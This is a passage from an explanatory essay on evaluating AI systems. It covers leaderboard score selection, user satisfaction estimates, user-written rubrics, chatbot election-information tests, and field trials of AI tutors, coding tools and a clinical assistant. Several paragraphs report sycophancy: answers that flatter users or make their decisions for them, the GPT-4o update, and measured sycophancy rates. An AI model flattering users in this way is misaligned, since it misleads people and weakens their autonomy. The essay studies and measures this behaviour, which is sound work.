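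Companies can also influence a leaderboard by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, to test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Every score depends partly on luck, so the best of ten scores is likely to be too high even if the ten versions are equally good. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A buyer who saw only the published score could not correct for this.

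Voters' standards change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. It rose even among votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individuals became harder to please. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023.

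Visitors' preferences between the models stayed much the same. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of votes that had a winner. So if the tax assistant's share of thumbs-ups falls over a year, the assistant may be no worse than before, and its customers may have used something better. A company can check by asking people to rate an old, unchanged model during the same period. When Chen and colleagues used other unchanged models in this way, most of the upward trend disappeared. However, they couldn't see the text of the requests, so some of the rise could still come from requests becoming harder in ways their data didn't capture.

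### Estimating satisfaction when few people give ratings

Most users never rate an answer, which makes it hard to measure how satisfied they are with answers to each kind of request. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) presents a method that combines a few real ratings with a model grader's predictions of the rest.

Suppose the tax assistant's developers want to know how satisfied customers are with its help on letters to clients, on a scale from 1 to 100. A model grader reads every conversation about these letters and predicts an average rating of 80. For a small random sample of the conversations, the developers also have customers' real ratings, which average 20 points lower than the grader's predictions. They therefore subtract 20 from 80 and estimate that the average rating across all the conversations is 60.

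With so few ratings, 60 could easily be wrong. The method therefore also considers how the grader's predictions relate to real ratings for other kinds of request. Say this relationship implies that letters to clients should score 70. The final estimate is a weighted average of 60 and 70, and the weight on 60 is:

σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the estimate of 60, and σ² is how much different kinds of request typically vary around the relationship. If d is 36 and σ² is 9, the weight is 0.2 and the final estimate is 68. With more ratings, d would shrink and the estimate would move back towards customers' ratings of these letters.

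Kawano and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 replies from 21 models. They divided the replies into 63 groups, one for each combination of model and type of conversation, and treated only 10% of the ratings as known. Estimates of a group's average rating were typically off by 2.5 points when they used those ratings alone, and by 1.5 points with the best version of the method.

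The grader predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.40, but its average predictions for the 63 groups had a correlation of 0.93 with the real averages. Errors on single replies largely cancel out when averaged over hundreds of replies. A developer could therefore use such a grader to find which kinds of request leave people dissatisfied, but not to identify which individual users are dissatisfied.

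The best version of the method also used information that many products lack, including whether the person had preferred the reply to an alternative. Its groups were kinds of conversation, and a developer who applied it to kinds of people would need to be careful, because it pulls the estimate for a group with few ratings towards the pattern in the others. If a chatbot serves speakers of one dialect unusually badly and few of them rate it, the estimate could hide much of the problem.

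The ratings also have to come from a random sample. When Kawano and colleagues selected replies that people had rejected about twice as often as the others, the estimates were wrong. Collecting more ratings didn't help, and adding the grader doesn't solve the problem either. Ordinary thumbs-up data has the same weakness, because users decide when to rate. A company could instead pick conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, though some would ignore the request.

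### What people say when an interviewer asks why

Even a perfect estimate of satisfaction would not show why people wanted the answer. Anthropic built an automated interviewer, a version of Claude, to learn how people use Claude's answers afterwards and how they feel about them. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the results of 80,508 interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, held over one week in December 2025.

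The interviewer asked people what they would want from AI if they had a magic wand, and then what this would make possible for them. Many began with productivity but described a different goal when asked the second question. People who wanted to automate their email, for example, wanted more time with their families. The largest group, 19%, mainly wanted to do better or more meaningful work, while 11% mainly wanted free time.

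This matters for evaluation because an AI system can succeed at the first goal and fail at the second. Half of the people interviewed mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% described time savings that proved illusory, nearly all from their own experience. Some spent the time checking the AI's work, and others were expected to do more. A French freelance programmer said the balance of work and rest hadn't changed at all. A test of how quickly a model drafts an email would give the same result for this programmer as for someone who now goes home early.

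When Anthropic asked users whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they hoped for, 81% said yes. But all the respondents were active users, so people who had tried AI and given up were missing. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. An interviewer who asks for the deeper hope behind a wish will usually get one, whether or not the person had it in mind when they last used the chatbot.

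### When should a developer override users' ratings?

Developers need evidence to justify ignoring a thumbs-up for an answer that flatters a user or makes the user's decisions, because they are claiming to know what is good for the user better than the user does.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's reflective side represents what they really want. This is reasonable for someone eating potato chips, but less obviously so for someone who is grieving and wants comfort more than criticism. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others, and that adults sometimes willingly hand over decisions. They also warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own, however kindly, may reduce that person's autonomy.

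In Anthropic's interviews, 10.8% of users were concerned that AI is too agreeable and 11.7% that it is too restricted, for example because it is paternalistic. People also generally don't want AI companies to decide how agreeable or restricted AI should be. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans trusted these companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

OpenAI's testers were right to be uneasy about the GPT-4o update, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable testers' instincts are. A company that held back every model a tester found slightly off might also hold back many good ones. Measuring sycophancy directly is better than relying on instinct, but someone still has to define it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice. It also says that how to define and measure good guidance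 remains an open question.

A developer can most easily justify overriding a user's rating when the answer contains a factual error. If the tax assistant wrongly tells a customer that a penalty doesn't apply, the developer can mark the answer as wrong without making a judgement about the customer's values. Asking the customer later might not help, since many people in Sharma's study who adopted false beliefs continued to believe them.

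For personal advice, better evidence would come from the users. A company could randomly give some people a more candid version of the chatbot, then ask both groups a few weeks later whether they were glad of the advice. It would need answers from many people, because the woman who wrote to her sister, for example, might regret a sensible message only because it arrived on a bad day. The company could also ask people in advance how blunt they want the chatbot to be. If the woman had asked for honest criticism before the quarrel, the company would have a good reason to give it to her, even if she then gave it a thumbs-down.

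## Evaluations written by users and outside groups

A company that relies on ratings and interviews still decides what counts as a good answer. In a *user-authored evaluation*, users or other people the system affects write the tasks or the scoring rules. They can also grade the answers or choose what to test.

Few evaluations let users or outside groups write the requests, set the scoring rules, and grade the responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write the requests and grade the responses, but nobody asks them to state a rule for grading. Project maintainers wrote the scoring rules for the coding benchmark FrontierCode.

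### Turning a complaint into a test

Suppose a customer complains that the assistant wrote a polite letter asking the tax office to cancel a late-filing penalty, and the office refused. She had been in hospital when the return was due. The assistant never asked why she was late, and she didn't realise that the reason mattered. A developer could turn her complaint into a repeatable test like this:

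1. Ask the customer what she wanted to achieve and what she wishes the assistant had done.
2. Save her request, with her permission and without her personal details. List separately the facts she would have given if asked, such as the dates of her hospital stay.
3. Write variants in which the customer has a different reason, no good reason, or gives the reason at once. Otherwise a model could pass by always asking about hospitals.
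4. Have the customer and a tax adviser write the scoring rules together.
5. Have both of them grade the same 20 answers separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules.
6. Fix the rules, check that a model grader agrees with both people on new answers, and run the test on every new version.

The scoring rules, or *rubric*, might look like this:

| Criterion | Who suggested it | Required? |
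|---|---|---|
| Finds out why the return was late before writing | Customer | Yes |
| Uses that reason in the letter | Customer | Yes |
| Doesn't invent facts or evidence | Tax adviser | Yes |
| Names the right penalty and tax year | Tax adviser | Yes |
| Sounds like something the customer would send unchanged | Customer | No |

An answer passes only if it meets all four required criteria. If the developer averaged all five criteria instead, a letter with an invented illness could still score 80%. Even this rubric doesn't include the tax office's decision, so it has to rely on the adviser's knowledge of what the office tends to accept.

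People outside AI companies can also publish tests of this kind. Weval, a website run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, lets them write prompts and describe in plain language what a good answer should contain. Publishing a test lets others criticise it but also lets developers train on the questions, so it helps to keep some questions private.

### Why people change their criteria as they grade

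People often find out what they want during the revision in step 5. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine people who build products on language models try a tool called EvalGen. The participants had to check how well a model had picked out names from 100 tweets. They edited criteria that EvalGen suggested and graded a sample of the outputs as good or bad. The tool then wrote several automatic checks for each criterion and kept the ones that best matched the grades.

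Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade some outputs to work out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two people had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, such as "Nike", but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns.

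Rules written in advance are incomplete because people can only cover cases they have imagined. As one participant in the study said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Everyone in the study had a rule against hashtags in the output, but two other participants disagreed about what should happen when the model found "#Nike" in a tweet and returned "Nike". One wanted to reject that output, and the other accepted it because the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second person's grades. A better model grader wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the written rule fits both readings.

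People who relax a criterion from "all" to "most" may be correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may be getting used to the model's mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 35 contain mostly proper nouns. Relaxing the criterion would raise the pass rate from 40% to 75% with no change in the model. Anyone who revises a rubric therefore has to regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones. One participant instead tried to stay consistent with earlier grades, twice giving a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable.

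It helps to look at some outputs before writing criteria. Two participants did so, and one of them noticed requirements that the model's instructions hadn't mentioned. A third participant, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. That won't catch everything, since a new model may make mistakes that none of the 20 examples contain.

The nine participants were developers who spent about an hour on a task the researchers supplied, and none of them was going to use the extracted names. People with a real goal might be more certain of what they want. But the doctor who wanted software to identify skin diseases had a real goal and still changed his mind about it during the interview. Although the models in the study are old, their age matters little here because the difficulty came mostly from people's own uncertainty about what they wanted.

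### A benchmark made from users' own requests

For *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked people for conversations they had already had with chatbots. In February 2024, 712 people from 23 countries took part. After removing duplicates and low-quality entries, the researchers had 1,846 cases from 15 chatbots. They named these cases the User Reported Scenarios. The participants also said what they had been trying to do, nearly always by choosing from six purposes.

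| Purpose | Share of English cases | Share of Chinese cases | GPT-4o's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 37% | 24% | 8.49 |
| Solving professional problems | 18% | 42% | 8.24 |
| Help with a text | 8% | 5% | 7.86 |
| Advice | 17% | 11% | 7.85 |
| Creative ideas | 12% | 9% | 7.83 |
| Leisure | 8% | 9% | 7.65 |

The researchers ran 1,024 of the cases on ten services. They wrote five criteria for each purpose and had GPT-4 score every answer against a reference answer. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, which counted as 8 out of 10. GPT-4o came first with an average of 8.15, followed by Claude 3 Opus (7.50) and Alibaba's Qwen-max (7.48). But Qwen-max scored highest at helping with texts (8.24), so someone who mainly wanted their emails polished would have picked the wrong service by following the overall ranking.

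GPT-4 may have favoured answers that resembled its own. In a check on 200 cases, GPT-4o and Claude scored about the same when Claude wrote the reference answers, but GPT-4o stayed ahead when Qwen both wrote the reference answers and did the grading. The ranking is out of date because all ten models are now obsolete, but the idea of organising tests by what users want is still in use. *RMTBench* (2025), a bilingual benchmark for chatbots that play characters, organises its scenarios this way.

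In Wang's benchmark, users supplied the requests and the purposes but had no say in the scoring. The researchers also kept only the first question from each conversation. They acknowledge that a model might lose marks for asking the user for more details, even if it would have given a good answer afterwards. The tax assistant could lose marks on such a test for asking the question its customer wanted it to ask.

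### Do these tests predict whether users will be satisfied?

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between benchmark scores and users' satisfaction, calculated across the six purposes rather than the ten services. For each purpose, they compared the services' average score with the average satisfaction of 420 people in the same survey. The correlation therefore means that people were happier with chatbots for finding facts than for leisure, and that the scores followed a similar pattern. It doesn't show that someone who switched to a higher-scoring service would be more satisfied. With only six data points, the 95% confidence interval would also be wide, from about 0.60 to 0.99.

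Another check did compare services, using five people's judgments of 400 pairs of answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the benchmark's. But the five judged answers on a screen, and people can approve of an answer when they read it and regret it later.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether user-written evaluations predict later satisfaction or outcomes, or whether they do so better than developer-written ones. Researchers could run one by scoring the same models on both kinds of evaluation, then asking each model's users a few weeks later whether they got what they wanted. For now, the argument for user-written evaluations rests mostly on content validity, meaning that they include requests and standards that developers would leave out.

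### Testing chatbots on voting questions

An outside group can ask every chatbot the same question and check the answers, which few individual users have time to do. Voting rules are a good subject for this because there is usually one right answer, and a voter who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot may not find out until the real one has passed.

In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models on common election questions, according to an article by some of the organisers in the Las Vegas Sun. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that most testers rated about half the answers inaccurate and more than a third incomplete or harmful. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

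The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test for the 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, by the nonprofit's founder (Gardner, 2026), reports on 151,872 answers from seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions covered 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor. To reflect what voters ask, the researchers took the wording from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which are based on popular searches.

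In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or wrong fact. Only 5.9% could have misled a voter in a way that mattered, such as by causing them to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. The number of voters who got a wrong answer depends on how many people use each service, so the 13.9% isn't an estimate of it.

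Search suggestions are a reasonable but imperfect source of questions. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, and the test covered both subjects. But in less publicized contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide how to vote. The test's 63 races included no such contests. These requests are rare overall. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations in one week were about elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

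### Did the test measure the product that voters use?

Researchers can type their questions into a chatbot's website, as a voter would, or use a *developer interface*, which lets other software query a model directly. Gardner's announcement doesn't say which method the test used, and the choice could affect the error rates.

Researchers like developer interfaces because they can use them to automate thousands of questions. But a company's own chatbot may add standing instructions, web searches or links to official sources. The organisers of the 2024 test warned that chatbots and developer interfaces don't always give the same answers, and Proof News reported that Anthropic and Meta had not extended their chatbots' election safeguards to their developer interfaces.

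If a chatbot gave wrong answers 15% of the time on its website and 50% of the time through the developer interface, a test that used both routes equally would produce an error rate of about 33%, which would be wrong for both. To measure the difference, researchers could ask the same questions by both routes on the same day, hide the route from the graders, and publish an error rate for each.

Results from the developer interface would still be useful, because some voters use apps other companies have built on the same model, but they can't replace results from the chatbot's own website.

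Some researchers have tested chatbots in the form that ordinary people use. States United's *AI and Elections* tested a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI, both in a private browsing session and with a history of visits to election-sceptic pages. Under every condition, the services were inconsistent about directing people to their state's official election website. This suggests that testing the finished product doesn't solve every problem, and one test account may not represent every voter. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers are studying how answers differ between users and think it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

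### What Anthropic's own test measured

Anthropic had also tested how often Claude searched the web before answering questions about the midterms. According to an update on its election safeguards, the company used more than 600 prompts, made by wording about 200 questions in three ways each. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information".

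Checking whether a model searches the web is sensible, since a model that relies on its training data will often have old dates. But voters care whether the answer is right, and a model can search the web and still get it wrong. The outside test scored the answers, so both results could be correct.

A fake polling company showed how chatbots' searches can fail. On October 20, Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its data. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good searched the chatbot answers it had already collected. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of them quoted a Wedgewood poll, including 298 from Copilot, 258 from ChatGPT, 147 from Claude and 13 from Gemini. Most of these answers cited websites that collect polls from many companies, so the chatbots had found recent information from sources that looked respectable.

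The chatbots don't deserve all the blame, because The New York Times and other major outlets had also picked up the polls. A test written in September might have counted Wedgewood's figures as correct. The nonprofit could find the problem later because it had kept the full answers and not just the scores, which is good practice for anyone running an evaluation.

The group's error rates are hard to compare with those from other outside tests. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots that found error rates of up to 48%. An incomplete answer may contain no false statement, and a voter guide has more room for mistakes than a short reply. Without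 the questions and the scoring rules, a reader can't tell whether the chatbots did worse in one study or the graders were stricter.

### Objections and possible remedies

People who volunteer to write tests may differ from other users. Wang and colleagues recruited mainly through a website for paid research participants, and they admit their sample may not match the people who use chatbots. Professional problems made up 42% of the Chinese cases but only 18% of the English ones, which could reflect a real difference between users or just who saw the advertisement. A developer can get more representative answers by inviting a random sample of its users and giving more weight to groups that rarely reply. This method misses people who have already stopped using the product, so the developer would have to recruit them separately.

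Users' questions also vary in quality. Some will be ambiguous, and others will have a wrong answer marked as correct. The researchers in Wang's study kept about half of the 3,560 conversations they would have had if every participant had supplied the minimum of five, although some people may have sent fewer. Experts can check the facts in a user's test, but they should be slower to remove questions that seem trivial or badly worded, because real requests are often like that.

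Small tests give imprecise results. If a community group writes 50 questions and a model gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 questions, it is between 5 and 6 points. Fifty questions are enough to reveal a serious fault, but usually too few to choose between two good models.

Sample size matters even more when researchers report results by group, which is often the best way to find out whom a product fails. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish questions about voting got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If one question in ten had been in Spanish, the combined rate would have been 15.8%, and a developer who saw only that figure would probably have missed the problem. However, the Spanish test used only four questions in three states, so its results are more useful as a reason to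 investigate than as a measure of how well chatbots serve Spanish speakers.

Users and outside groups also have conflicting values, and these can affect which questions they put in a test. Innovating for the Public Good included questions based on common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. A group with other political concerns might have chosen attacks on Republicans. Either choice gives a partial view of how chatbots handle political attacks, though it doesn't make the answers to those questions wrong. Researchers can include both kinds of questions and publish the results separately.

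When two groups want opposite things from the same answer, reporting their results separately doesn't settle what the developer should do. Unless the chatbot can ask each user what they prefer, the developer has to choose, and it should say whose standard it used. This problem doesn't arise with a registration deadline, so averaging across graders with different politics makes more sense for facts than for judgements about fairness.

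Most users know little about rare dangers, so their tests can't replace those written by specialists. But the specialists don't have to work for the developer. Election officials, for example, know which mistakes can stop someone from voting, including unusual ones that neither an AI company nor a typical voter would think to test.

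## Trials of AI in real use

Even a good scoring rule, whoever writes it, grades only a model's answers. In a *field trial*, researchers measure what happens to people who use an AI system for their own purposes, ideally comparing them with a randomly chosen group without it. The result reflects things most tests leave out, such as students who ask poor questions, ignore good answers or never open the program.

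### How to read a trial's results

In the 2025–26 school year, about 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week did better on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But the most motivated students may have used the tutor more, and they might have done just as well without it. If a lottery decides who gets the tutor, the two groups should be about equally motivated. Any difference in scores too large to be chance then comes from being given access to the tutor.

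Researchers usually report the difference in *standard deviations* (SD), which lets them compare tests with different scales. This *effect size* is:

(average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If students with the tutor average 63 points and the others average 60, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

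The main result is normally the *intent-to-treat* effect, which compares everyone assigned to the AI with everyone assigned to the other group, whether or not they used it. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.4 SD but only a quarter of the students use it, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.1 SD. Leaving out the students who never logged in would make the effect look larger, but it would also undo the random assignment, because the keen students would stay in.

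### Three trials of AI tutors

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes a trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. A lottery decided which mathematics classes would use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to teach and not just give answers. Teachers in both groups had the same five to six hours of training. In the Gemini classes, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class discussed it together. The researchers asked for 12 hours of use over eight weeks, and classes averaged about 15 hours.

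*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in daily remedial mathematics sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Some grades practised on Khan Academy, a learning website, and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other grades had their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools also included practice software, but without a conversational AI.

The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o that could draw on each course's materials. Barshay reports that the provost asked for a trial before the university offered the assistant to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports on the trial, in which a randomly chosen half of the 30 instructors added the assistant to their courses in the autumn of 2025.

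| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Low scorers in grades 6 to 8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What the lottery assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | 69% reached 12 hours | Median student sent messages on a third of practice days | About 15% used it at least once |
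| Outcome | Mathematics test by an outside firm | District's standard mathematics test | Final course grades |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |

An average student would have risen to about the 60th percentile in Sierra Leone and the 53rd in Tennessee, and fallen to the 36th in Maryland.

### Why the tutors' results differ

The most obvious difference between the trials is how much students used the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the teacher planned the lesson around Gemini, so students used it unless they missed class. In Tennessee, teachers gave students time to practise but left them to ask for help themselves. Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos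 told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

*Access is Not Enough* reports two trials of an AI reading program in which nearly half of the children left to use it by themselves never did, even though they had dedicated sessions. Adding a human helper increased use but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, didn't improve the children's reading scores. Low use can explain why a tutor has little effect, but increasing use doesn't always improve learning.

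The comparison groups also differed. Many students in Tennessee's comparison grades were already practising on good software, and Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy without the AI. In Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, the other classes continued with ordinary lessons. The Gemini classes got tablets or computers, paired work and a new lesson structure along with Gemini, so the 0.26 SD is their combined effect. The researchers call it an integrated approach and say that the teachers' contribution was essential. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

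Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone. The benefit rose by about 0.2 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in a student's starting score. A student who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, similar to the gain among low scorers in Tennessee. Some of the apparent difference between the two trials may come from which students they enrolled.

### Doubts about the Maryland result

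The assistant seems unlikely to have lowered grades overall by so much, because so few students used it. The estimated loss across all the courses was 0.29 SD, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If the 15% of students who used the assistant accounted for the whole loss, they would have lost about 1.9 SD each (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to take an average student down to the 3rd percentile. About 40% of those users had only one session.

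Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection and considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong. He also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. The others had left it to answer directly, so most students got little tutoring from it.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if their instructors taught differently because it was available. Chance is also a serious possibility with 30 instructors, since a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. Instructors knew which group they were in and normally decide grades themselves, whereas in Sierra Leone the outside firm calculated scores without knowing which classes had used Gemini. Liu and colleagues also found a large drop in recorded participation,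 such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes. The drop is worth investigating, but the trial is weak evidence that the assistant itself made students learn less.

Other university trials have found benefits when instructors gave more guidance. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised paper exams. In Chile, emails that only encouraged economics students to use a course chatbot didn't improve their midterm results. Before the final exam, randomly chosen students received emails about using the chatbot as a tutor, with prompts that asked it for step-by-step guidance and practice questions. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* reports that their exam performance rose by 0.22 standard deviations.

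*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university in Maryland was still holding off on a wider release in October.

### Could earlier tests have predicted the tutors' effects?

Developers had reason to think their AI tutors could teach. Google Cloud says that raters preferred LearnLM, Google's family of models for education, when they judged qualities such as guidance and the correction of mistakes. Such a comparison can suggest which model teaches better, but it doesn't predict how much students will learn from that model.

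A test with real learners comes closer to real use. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a small trial with 165 students in five British schools. LearnLM drafted messages to students, and expert tutors checked them before sending. These students did at least as well as those taught by human tutors without AI. The result correctly suggested that the AI could help, but nobody would be checking Gemini's messages in Sierra Leone. *StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutoring without a supervisor and found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for people studying for the GRE, an exam for graduate school. However, the participants had joined a study and had a tutoring session to attend, which is not how most students in Tennessee encountered Khanmigo.

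Earlier field trials would have given the best forecasts. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in 11 schools in Ghana in which students used an AI mathematics tutor twice a week and gained about 0.36 SD. That is reasonably close to the result in Sierra Leone, where the timetable was similar. They also report that trials of older mathematics software, mostly from before chatbots, generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD. A school district in Tennessee could have made a good prediction from that range without considering anything new about Khanmigo. Almost no one would have predicted the Maryland result, if it is real.

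### Programmers who felt faster

In 2025, METR ran a field trial with 16 experienced software developers. Each worked on about 15 tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks were part of the developers' normal work on projects they already knew well.

Before they started, the developers' average forecast implied that AI would shorten a 100-minute task to 76 minutes. After the study, they thought it had taken 80 minutes. METR's measurements implied that it took 119 minutes, with a 95% interval from 102 to 139.

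They were therefore wrong about the direction of the effect even after finishing the work. An employer who surveyed them would have heard that the tools were saving a fifth of their time. They weren't getting the speed they thought they were, though they might still have had good reasons to like AI, for instance if it made the work less tiring.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspects that people need much longer to learn these tools than they expect. He points out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor, the main AI tool in the study. The result may therefore apply more to developers in their first weeks with a tool than to those who have used it for a year.

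Coding benchmarks couldn't have predicted the slowdown because they measured whether a model solved a problem, not how long a developer would spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. Maintainers rejected many patches that passed the tests, which suggests that checking can take substantial time.

### When participants won't work without AI

In February 2026, METR published an update on its second trial, which used newer tools. Dubach, a technology commentator, summarises the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers returning from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The 95% intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits, so neither rules out a slowdown.

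METR (2026) considers these figures an unreliable measure of AI's effect. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these may be the people it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who applied. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

Developers who took part could still keep tasks out of the random assignment, and 30% to 50% said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 40% on five of them and make no difference to the rest, an average saving of 20%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial includes one task that AI speeds up and five that it doesn't. The measured saving falls to about 7% (40%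 ÷ 6), even if the researchers time every task perfectly.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, based on conversations with participants. That seems reasonable, and coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown is no longer a useful estimate for experienced developers. But developers' reports of their own speed were misleading in the first study, and METR still lacks a good measurement to replace the 19% estimate.

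A researcher could randomly assign developers to an older or a newer model, so that no one has to give up AI. This would answer a different question, how much the newer model adds, but probably the one that matters to a company whose developers already use AI every day.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The company built AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a serious one. The officer can ignore the light.

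*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. According to Devex, a news site on international development, OpenAI and Penda Health published the study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. All the clinicians who used the tool and answered a survey said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. But an error doesn't always harm the patient. For example, many people recover from a minor infection whatever the clinician prescribes.

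In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients after the visit. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients without knowing their group, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed the reported problems.

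Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The raw rate can be higher with AI while the adjusted odds are lower because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At another, 90 saw an officer with AI and 585 saw one without. If treatment fails more often at the first clinic, with or without AI, the AI group's raw rate will look worse even if the tool helps.

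The adjusted estimate is also uncertain. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool didn't significantly reduce treatment failure and that any benefit is probably modest. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, a larger effect than most medical tools achieve.

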